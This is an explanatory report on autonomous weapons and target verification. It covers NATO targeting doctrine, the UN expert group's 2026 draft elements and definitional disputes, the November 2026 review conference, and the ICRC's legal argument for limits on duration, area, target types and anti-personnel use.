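# Autonomous weapons and the checking of targets: the dispute over human judgement, system confidence and separate checks

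## How a target is identified, verified and attacked

An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, both define it in roughly these terms. United Nations texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and states have argued for years over whether the definition should list "identify" alongside "select" and "engage".

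Such weapons have existed for decades. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and goes from search to firing without input from its operator. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. Phalanx shoots at missiles and aircraft, mostly where there are no civilians. Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. However, the Turkish news channel Anews pointed out in November 2026 that an autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence.

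The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) say this is because the weapon is triggered by its surroundings and not only by a user's command, so people make part of the decision to use force further in advance than they would with other weapons. The law requires somebody to establish that a target is lawful, but the particular target may not yet have come into view when the last person acts.

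### Drones, guided missiles and systems that only recommend

The crew of a remotely piloted drone can watch its camera feed, choose the target and release the weapon themselves. Flying part of the route on autopilot does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, because that depends on who or what picks the target.

A guided missile may steer itself for its whole flight after a person has chosen its target. US policy classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous because it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, made a similar distinction in a 2019 discussion paper. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", the time and place at which a person has judged the target will be. Other weapons apply force to a "what", and sensor data determine the time and place.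 Article 36 puts some guided missiles in this second group, along with landmines, naval mines and missile-defence systems.

A decision-support system only finds or ranks possible targets. The Pentagon's Project Maven labels objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. A person makes at least one decision between the system's output and a strike, though Sari notes that the operator's role can shrink to confirming the system's suggestions.

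### NATO's targeting process

Armed forces had procedures for checking targets long before machines took over any of the work. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out the alliance's version. It does not cover close combat or limit self-defence, so much of the shooting in war falls outside it, but it shows what a military organisation does when it has time. The process for targets known in advance is called "deliberate targeting". It starts with a political decision by the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments are represented, on the broad sets of targets that planners may consider.

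The next step is target development, in which intelligence staff locate objects, people or organisations of interest and build a file on each. The file must cover at least the target's identity, location, function, significance and description. This can be quick for an obvious military object, but a complex target, or one close to civilian buildings, takes more time and intelligence collection. The analysts then assess how losing the target would affect the adversary and how the adversary might compensate. A target that meets the standard can go forward as a candidate.

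Quality control tests the intelligence in the file. NATO's intelligence staff coordinate this at least one level of command above the joint task force running the operation. The purpose is to get a wider group of analysts, not only those who assembled the file, to agree on what the target does.

Legal validation is part of a broader review led by the operations staff. A board under the task force commander, supported by intelligence officers and a legal adviser, considers whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking them. Protected sites go on a no-strike list. NATO still requires a legal assessment before any engagement, and warns that calling something a "target"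 does not make it lawful to attack.

Staff match weapons to targets and estimate the likely harm to civilians. NATO treats that estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. The commander then approves a prioritised list of targets, which amounts to a formal order to engage. If the expected civilian harm is more than the commander has authority to accept, the decision goes to a higher level of command.

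The last check is positive identification, just before the strike. The forces carrying out the attack confirm that the object is the target in the file by sight, electronic emissions, an identification friend-or-foe system or other technical means. NATO describes the result as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective. The identification has to get both the object's location and its function right, because a building's use may have changed since the board met.

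NATO uses dynamic targeting for targets that appear only during operations or that planners lost and then found again. It applies to the current period of operations, usually the next 24 hours, and follows the sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess". Surveillance detects something that may be a target. Further sensors identify it and fix its coordinates, and staff make a first estimate of the risks. Tracking then continues without a break, partly to keep the identification valid and partly to see whether civilians are nearby. In the "target" step, staff settle the legal and civilian-harm restrictions, choose the weapon and obtain final approval. After the strike, they exploit any opportunity it creates and assess whether it had the intended effect.

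Sari describes this as applying the same criteria less formally and in a more compressed way. The compression brings more risk, which NATO allows the commander to accept, within the law, for the most urgent targets. NATO also notes that a target in a city may require data from several sensors or sources before anyone has enough confidence to approve the attack.

In Sari's view, autonomous weapons will for the foreseeable future perform only tasks near the end of the targeting process, such as matching an object to a stored description, and will build on work that people or other systems have already done. These tasks include the one that requires a person or system to observe the actual object.

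### Target profiles and confidence scores

Every weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, the stored set of features against which it compares what its sensors detect. Article 36 describes the operation as a chain of sensor, analysis and force. The sensor produces data, a mechanism or program compares them with the profile, and the weapon strikes if they match and other conditions allow it. The profile can be very crude. In a typical anti-personnel mine, it is a spring that gives way under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, including both soldiers and farmers. An anti-vehicle mine set to about 150 kilograms excludes most people on foot, but a tractor can trigger it as well as a tank.

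The profile is therefore usually wider than the set of things that the user wants to hit. Narrowing it may cause the weapon to pass over a real target whose sensor data do not fit closely enough. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with it has to know that civilian vehicles also fit the profile, and ask what else is on the road.

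*Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute article in which Sari applies his analysis to fielded systems, describes Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and listens for radar signals. Harpy compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon with an electro-optical seeker, can learn the characteristics of target types before a strike and look for them in the image. It recognises targets by visible features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, because a camera cannot detect an object's legal status.

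Recognition systems of this kind commonly give each match a confidence score, a number for how strongly the data fit the profile. People set a threshold in advance, and the weapon may treat an object as a target only if its score reaches that threshold. How often such matches are correct depends on the system's calibration and error rates, so the score alone does not establish it.

### The law on verifying a target

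International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has a rule of distinction that allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage.

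Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule of precaution requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, to choose weapons and methods that limit the harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

The duty to verify targets is one of these precautions. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify ..." are not civilians or civilian objects, do not enjoy special protection, as hospitals do, and are military objectives that the Protocol does not forbid them to attack. The duty falls on people, but the article does not specify the means they must use. Sari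 divides the work of verification into four parts, and lawyers disagree about how much of it a machine may do for them. Sari also points out that verification must come before the judgement on proportionality, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

The duty extends only to what is "feasible". NATO takes this to mean what is practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time and the information reasonably available. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists practical factors that include whether alternatives exist and whether a force needs to keep certain weapons for more important targets later. The same check may therefore be feasible for a force with a second sensor overhead but not for one without.

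The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, but China and Russia are. Sari and the ICRC hold that the duty of verification is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The duty leaves room for dispute over how sure an attacker must be. NATO's doctrine presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation to that passage, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one may require more certainty than combat allows. The allies had not agreed on the standard of proof for human beings before the question of a machine's threshold arose.

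States use the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. After informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and to other states, international bodies and non-governmental organisations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its mandate from 2023 was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. Under the consensus rule, one state can block what all the others want. The group adopted a set of elements on 4 September 2026. At the review conference that November, more than 95 countries supported a treaty, by the count of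 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, but Anews reported that the conference agreed only to give the group another two years, 2027 and 2028, and left the legal form open.

### Three senses of "checkable"

People on all sides of this debate want the use of force to be checkable, and they do not always mean the same thing.

They may mean that a person or another device can test the finding that a target is lawful while there is still time to stop the attack. Quality control and positive identification do this in NATO's process. Only this kind of checking can save the people a mistaken strike would hit.

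They may mean that an investigator can review the decision afterwards. NATO calls for formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially during target development and when the commander approves the target. For an autonomous weapon, the record would also have to include what the sensors detected and how the system matched it to the profile. Such a record helps to establish responsibility and perhaps to prevent similar mistakes, but even a full record of a wrongful strike is not evidence that anyone checked the target at the time.

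Or they may mean that other states can verify that a government is keeping a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have more trouble telling apart two identical-looking munitions when only one has software that waits for an operator's approval. Published accounts of attacks don't always establish how far people were involved either, as Anews notes. Even if a government checked every target carefully and kept excellent records, other states would have to take its word for it if those records were secret.

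## What the expert group agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, at the end of the last session under its mandate. Its substantive part is a set of elements, about twenty paragraphs that define lethal autonomous weapons, prohibit the use of some and list measures for keeping people in control of the rest. The elements are not a treaty, as France and Portugal reminded other delegations the day before the adoption. Turkey joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

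Since 2024 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had worked from the rolling text, a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, includes the versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. Further versions followed on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcripts of the final session, the Chair says he put the June version into a draft report on 7 July and circulated further suggestions on 11 August. He issued a revised draft on 3 September.

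The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement. The final wording was not available for the comparison that follows, which relies on the drafts, the Chair's account of his changes and what delegates said in open session. The UN produces its transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. The drafts do not show which governments wanted which changes, so this is known only where delegates said so.

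### A definition based on capability

Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group calls a "characterization". The December version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, defines the system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The June 2026 version uses the same three verbs.

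Shortly before the adoption, the Chair put the group's understanding of the paragraph on record. According to the UN transcript of 4 September, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Ireland had warned on 31 August that a reference to design would open a loophole. On the Chair's reading, marketing a munition as a supervised weapon does not take it out of the definition if it can also find and strike targets unsupervised.

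Delegations also argued over the word "lethal". Israel, Greece and South Korea wanted the main sentence to refer to "lethal force". Belgium feared that this would leave out cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill, and Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise. Subparagraph (b) makes the choice of wording matter less. In the December version, a weapon stays within the definition even if a particular use only injures people or destroys objects, and the Chair insisted on 4 September that states read the subparagraph together with the main sentence. A munition that attacks unoccupied radars can therefore still fall within the definition.

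### The dispute over "identify"

The Chair dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it in December, as Sari recounts in his Lieber Institute article. The May version referred only to selecting and engaging targets, and treated identification as part of selection. Whether to include "identify" was still unsettled at the September 2025 session. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the Chair offered a revised definition that week and that delegations spent the Friday on wording from the ICRC about a weapon's "critical functions", meaning the tasks in the definition. The Chair explained the changes in the December text to observers on 28 January 2026, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). By August, the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage" had open support. Nigeria, which attends as an observer,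 thought that they described the functions that distinguish these weapons from others.

The extra verb can make the definition narrower. The verbs are joined by "and", so on a strict reading a system must perform all three tasks without human intervention to meet the definition. An operator might confirm from a radar picture that the contacts in an area are military vehicles, then leave the weapon to choose among them. A government could claim that the weapon was not autonomous because a person had done the identifying, even though no person had chosen the vehicle it hit. Sari reports the concern that a nominal human contribution to a single function could take a weapon outside the definition. He would return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification.

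His more basic objection is that people do part of the identification for every weapon of this kind when they build the target profile and set the threshold for a match. If "identify" included that work, no existing system would identify targets alone, and the definition would cover none of them. The group avoided this result in December through subparagraph (a), which keeps a weapon within the definition even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. As a result, the subparagraph now determines much of the definition's scope, which the choice of verbs was supposed to determine.

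### Targets that a person has already determined

By June 2026, subparagraph (a) had come to exclude a system from the definition when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. The definition therefore does not cover a missile that homes in by itself on a tank that the missile's crew has chosen. Sari supports the exclusion because the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. If people have picked out that object, the weapon is not selecting its target.

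On 31 August, according to the UN transcript, Bangladesh argued that the phrase "specific group of targets" might let a system find individual targets within a broad category. It preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had determined each one. Panama and Colombia backed the same wording, which they credited to the ICRC. South Korea considered the word "specific" redundant, and Spain would accept it only before "group", where the Chair had put it.

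The next day, 1 September, Norway tested the Chair's wording with examples, according to the UN transcript. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would be a specific target. A column of enemy tanks on a particular road would be a specific group, even if nobody had singled out the individual tanks, because they were together in one place at one time. Enemy fighters A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would not form such a group, so a weapon sent after all three would remain within the definition.

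Ireland argued that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the engagement, and the Chair tried out the phrase "and the moment of engagement". Such a condition would make the exclusion harder to satisfy, so more weapons would come under the definition.

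Israel objected that the essential question was who determined the target, and that a person had already made that judgement. China said that forces had used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. The condition would therefore cover many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous. Britain suggested wording about the "circumstances" of engagement, and the United States suggested the "timing" of the attack. Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, because they depend on the weather and the enemy, and proposed a duty to take the anticipated circumstances into account.

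The understanding the Chair recorded on 4 September settles part of this. A specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they define only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. That answers Bangladesh's concern about categories, if states later follow the Chair's explanation. But he did not mention time or circumstances, or require the members of a group to be in the same place, as Norway had assumed. An officer might identify a military convoy at noon, and by three o'clock it might have split up or civilian lorries might have joined it.

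He also did not explain how closely a person must examine a target to determine it. An officer who accepts a computer's list of forty vehicles after a few seconds could claim to have determined a specific group of targets. That approval might put the attack outside the definition even though it added nothing to the computer's finding. The officer would still have the ordinary legal duty to verify the targets, but the expert group's additional measures would not cover the weapon. For this reason, New Zealand wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt weapons from safeguards that would otherwise be relevant.

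The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with a definition based on capability. Harpy, an Israeli munition that detects radars, can select its own target within an area. If an officer launches it at one radar whose position is already known, a person has determined the target and the exclusion appears to apply. But the Chair said that capability governs the whole paragraph, "including the manner of engagement". On that view, Harpy would be an autonomous weapon however the officer used it. The group called the definition a working one and left room to change it, but a treaty would have to settle this point.

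### The prohibitions

The December text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause superfluous injury, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon against civilians or civilian objects. Weapons law already contains these rules. For targeting, the most useful provision, which became paragraph 32 of the July draft, prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as a practical expression of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. In the December version, the test depends on the circumstances of use, so a munition could meet it over open sea but not over a town.

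Paragraph 34 of the July draft dealt with making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair deleted it on 3 September because he could not find an acceptable verb. According to the UN transcript of that day, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers and the risk that weapons would end up with other users. The Chair suggested that the matter could be taken up again in future negotiations.

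### Human judgement and control

In the December text, context-appropriate human judgement and control is "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it through several measures:

- They should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Lawyers disagree over whether a machine may carry out any of that assessment.
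- The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, for example through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system should not be able to change the parameters of its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

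The ICRC described paragraph 36(a)–(d) of the July draft as practical guidance of this kind and urged states to keep its detail. None of the December measures requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could comply by deciding, before activation, where and for how long the weapon may search and how many times it may fire. On 4 September, Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that a system may act autonomously within mission parameters a person has already authorised.

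The Chair scheduled the last discussion of these paragraphs for an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. He had told delegations he was seeking a compromise between "all sides of the spectrum". A few days after the adoption, he summarised the result for the committee preparing the review conference. According to the transcript of that meeting, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed a requirement of human control and judgement and a specification of how people exercise it.

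### The limit on types of target

Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", which are objects whose character makes them military, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives because of their location, use or intended purpose. A bridge on a supply route or a house where soldiers have taken up positions may qualify.

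The ICRC traces the restriction to the version of 12 May 2025 and also cites the version of 18 December. But the December text refers only to "military objects", and a commander can't tell from that looser term whether the house qualifies. The restriction was no longer in the July 2026 draft. The ICRC asked the group to put it back as a new part of paragraph 36, mainly because an object that is military only because of how it is used can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. Restoring the restriction is not among the changes the Chair listed on 3 September.

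The deletion changes what armed forces may use these weapons to attack, but not which weapons meet the definition. With the restriction, a state could still have used Harpy against air-defence radars, but it could not have sent an autonomous weapon to look for buses carrying troops. Without it, such an attack is subject to the general rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and to any limits the commander sets. Recognising a bus on camera is much easier than establishing who is inside, so the text after the deletion does not rule out the uses in which a target profile gives the least information about whether the target is lawful.

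### Testing, and the clause on predictability

The December text lists steps that states "should" take before deploying an autonomous weapon and throughout its life. They should review its legality, and do so again after changes that significantly affect how it identifies, selects or engages targets. They should also test it, including in realistic simulations, train its users, and reduce both bias in data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to the ICRC, the July draft required testing in realistic and variable operational environments. A simulation under one set of conditions would not meet that requirement.

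There was still dispute over how far such steps would bind anyone. The December list opens with the words "in addition to their legal obligations", which implies that the steps are not legal obligations themselves. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), asked the group to delete the phrase and negotiate the text into a binding instrument.

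The Chair left the clause on predictability and traceability out of the December 2025 version but had restored it by 5 June 2026, as paragraph 15C. It became paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. The clause requires the functions a weapon uses to identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari takes this to mean that the operator must be able to anticipate how the system will perform a task and account afterwards for how it performed.

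The ICRC called the clause essential and linked it to the prohibition in paragraph 32, since users cannot limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. Some delegations objected that the four terms were not agreed concepts in international humanitarian law and that states understood them differently. The Chair acknowledged the objection on 3 September but kept the provision because it mattered to a large number of delegations, and he clarified what the concepts require in this context. He also softened a related passage so that states would be asked to ensure only that people can understand the weapon, not that they do, because he reasoned that nobody can guarantee another person's understanding.

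The clause would mainly affect systems that learn to recognise targets from examples, whose matches are harder to explain than a match between a radar signal and an entry in a library. It does not change which weapons the definition covers. The word "adequately" leaves each state to decide how much predictability is enough. Turkey also put on record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A state that took this view could consider its own weapon traceable without giving outsiders a way to test the claim.

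### Scores, second checks and human targets

The December rolling text does not mention confidence scores or a threshold that a match must reach before a weapon may strike. It does not require a second sensor, a separate model or any other independent means of verifying a target. It covers the duty to verify targets only indirectly, through a general reference to precautions in attack. Neither the ICRC's description of the July draft nor the Chair's accounts of the later changes and the adopted report mention any of these.

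Some of the agreed provisions come close to requiring a measured error rate or a second sensor. A state that tests whether target identification is adequately reliable will probably have to measure how often the system is wrong at a given threshold. A commander who has to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects may decide that one sensor is not enough in a city. But a state could also conclude that a single sensor with a good test record satisfies the same provisions. States with very different arsenals could accept provisions this general more easily, and the provisions leave the technical standard to whoever builds or buys the weapon.

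The July draft also contained no prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed one, which would have covered any weapon triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The Chair did not mention this prohibition in his account of his September revisions.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW's parties, at the review conference, consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, the parties already disagreed about how to continue. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the text, some of them fundamental. It argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining issues, and wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions"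 and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Britain and China each called for a new mandate that all or most parties could accept, without committing themselves to a treaty.

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The proposal failed. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Campaigners blamed both countries for blocking stronger language, and Russia in particular for obstructing the talks.

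The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

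The published counts of supporters measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In November, it counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the conference. The ICRC cited 163 states that had called for an instrument to be negotiated, in a UN General Assembly committee resolution the month before. RTS reported that a majority of countries at the conference favoured binding rules. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but a binding protocol would still need consensus in the CCW.

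## The view that people must judge lawfulness before activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC position paper dated December 2025, sets out its detailed legal case for them. Its central claim is that the people who activate such a weapon must already be satisfied that every strike it may make will be lawful. Many governments and campaigners who want a treaty share this concern for human judgement but disagree about how much a treaty should ban.

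### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The legal duties in an attack fall on the people who plan it, decide on it or carry it out.
2. Whether a target is lawful depends on its circumstances, which can change until the moment of the strike.
3. People may use machines for technical tasks, but they can't delegate the judgement that an attack is lawful.
4. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention.
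5. Therefore, the users must satisfy themselves, at activation, that every strike the weapon may make will be lawful.

Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide upon an attack, which supports the claim that the law's duties fall on people. The ICRC adds that states and armed groups, as abstract entities, can obey the law only through what human beings decide and do. A person decides to launch a weapon, even though people sometimes speak of the weapon "deciding" to strike.

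Circumstances matter because an object must meet the definition of a military objective at the time of the strike. A hotel may meet it while troops sleep there and stop meeting it when they leave. In the ICRC's view, such assessments also involve values, so nobody can reduce them entirely to a formula.

The claim about delegation is more open to dispute. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks, but holds that people must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack in question. But matching a signal to an entry in a library of hostile radars is already a large part of finding that its source is a military objective. Lawyers who would let a machine carry out part of the verification treat more of this work as technical than the ICRC does.

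The conclusion also depends on when an attack begins. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. If a weapon strikes hours after its launch, the attack might begin at the strike, or the whole mission might be a single attack. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, and acknowledges that others disagree. One of its reasons is that people can make the required assessments only before activation, which will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine may make some of them later. It also cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually apply to attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

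If each engagement is a separate attack, a commander cannot offset one unlawful strike against nine lawful ones, and must normally weigh the military advantage of each strike separately when judging proportionality. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that belong together, such as strikes by several munitions on the radars of one air-defence system. The commander may then consider what each strike contributes to defeating the whole system.

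The standard is demanding, but it doesn't require certainty. Users must account for relevant, reasonably foreseeable changes, so an accident nobody could have foreseen would not show that they had judged badly. The ICRC says that even after a sound judgement at activation, users must keep collecting information during the attack where feasible, and do everything feasible to call it off if the target turns out to be civilian. Critics reply that nobody can finish verifying a target that has not yet appeared, which is an objection to relying on the judgement at activation alone.

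### Limits on the weapon's use

No commander could make this judgement about a weapon that was free to search a city for a week, so the ICRC proposes restricting the weapon enough that its users can foresee what it might do. Suppose an officer sends a munition to look for tanks on two kilometres of road for twenty minutes, with permission to strike once. If she has just watched the road through a drone's camera, she can form a reasonable idea of what might trigger a strike. She can't do so for a munition that will search a whole district for twelve hours and may strike thirty times.

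The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit how long an autonomous weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover and how many targets it may engage. The treaty would allow only certain types of target, and only settings with no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, users would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. A weapon that did not allow this would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

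Each limit covers something that the others miss. A tank parked beside a school is still a lawful type of target, but a strike on it could kill children, so the setting matters too. A street that is empty at activation may fill up later, so duration also matters. If the officer's forecast is wrong despite these limits, somebody watching may be able to stop the weapon.

Earlier treaties contain similar limits. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 1996 protocol on landmines provides for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines remain active. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition can detect and engage a single object and has features that destroy or deactivate it. These treaties show that states can write rules on duration and the number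 of strikes, though the weapons they covered were much simpler than a munition that uses image recognition.

The ICRC also points out that armed forces already observe many of these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC fears that munitions that search for their own targets, swarms and artificial intelligence will erode this practice. But governments that have limited their use of older weapons may not accept limits on newer ones, which they may be buying because they want to use them more widely.

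These limits won't help users who don't understand the weapon. To foresee its effects, they need to know how its sensors work, what fits its target profile and how it responds to bad weather or enemy deception. The ICRC compares activating a weapon without this knowledge to blind firing, and wants to ban weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

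Its particular concern is systems that go on learning after activation and swarms whose behaviour emerges from the interaction of many machines. Its final recommendations are broader, though, and describe weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable. A recognition model can be hard to explain even if its training ended before deployment, but its developers can test the same version that soldiers will use. A treaty that did not distinguish such a model from one that changes during the mission could ban far more weapons than the argument about learning after activation supports.

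### Why the ICRC would allow attacks on tanks but not buses

The ICRC's limit on target types would restore the earlier drafts' restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC explains the reason using the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a military objective while the soldiers are using it, but after they get off, it returns to civilian service and the law protects it again.

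An autonomous weapon could easily miss this change. Suppose its users activate it at eight o'clock, with a profile that fits the bus, because they know that troops are on board. The weapon finds the bus at nine, when it is full of commuters. The bus has the same shape, size and engine heat as it did at eight, so it matches the profile just as well. Improving the weapon's ability to recognise buses would not solve the problem.

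A tank that is a military objective will probably still be one an hour later, and it is also easier to distinguish from civilian objects. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers, when civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving similar trucks. When an object may become a target because of its intended purpose, attackers have to work out how the enemy plans to use it, and the signs of those plans vary too much for a standard profile.

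The limit reduces the risk but does not remove it. A civilian vehicle may resemble a troop carrier closely enough to trigger a strike. If the users could reasonably have expected that, the ICRC regards activating the weapon as an indiscriminate attack. The limit also has a military drawback, because an enemy can avoid these weapons by moving troops in buses. An army could still attack such a bus after a person had identified it.

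### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC's proposed ban would apply to autonomous weapons whose trigger or target profile is a person. It would not cover a munition that homes in on tanks, even though the munition may kill their crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle. States drew a similar line in the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal.

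The legal argument is that a person's status can change faster than a vehicle's, and often depends on intentions that no sensor measures. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft could look the same on camera whatever his motive. If he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, he is not taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may not attack him on that ground. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him for as long as he is taking part.

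Surrender is similarly hard to recognise. There is no agreed way to express it, and governments disagree even on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may make almost the same movements as one preparing to fire. A soldier whose wounds protect him from attack may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical care.

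The ICRC adds that using weapons that can't recognise these signs may amount to denial of quarter, or fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It says the danger is greatest when an army uses the weapons in swarms or large numbers, since many of the people they select may already be wounded or trying to surrender.

This reasoning does not show that every use of autonomous weapons against people would be unlawful. The ICRC says only that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which such use would not carry a significant risk of violations. An artillery shell can't recognise surrender either, and the law does not ban artillery. But a gun crew chooses where and when the shell will land, using what it knows about the people there, whereas the users of an autonomous weapon may not know who will be attacked or when. This difference supports a strong presumption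 against such weapons, but a complete ban requires a further judgement, either about ethics or about how armies would behave if the ban had exceptions.

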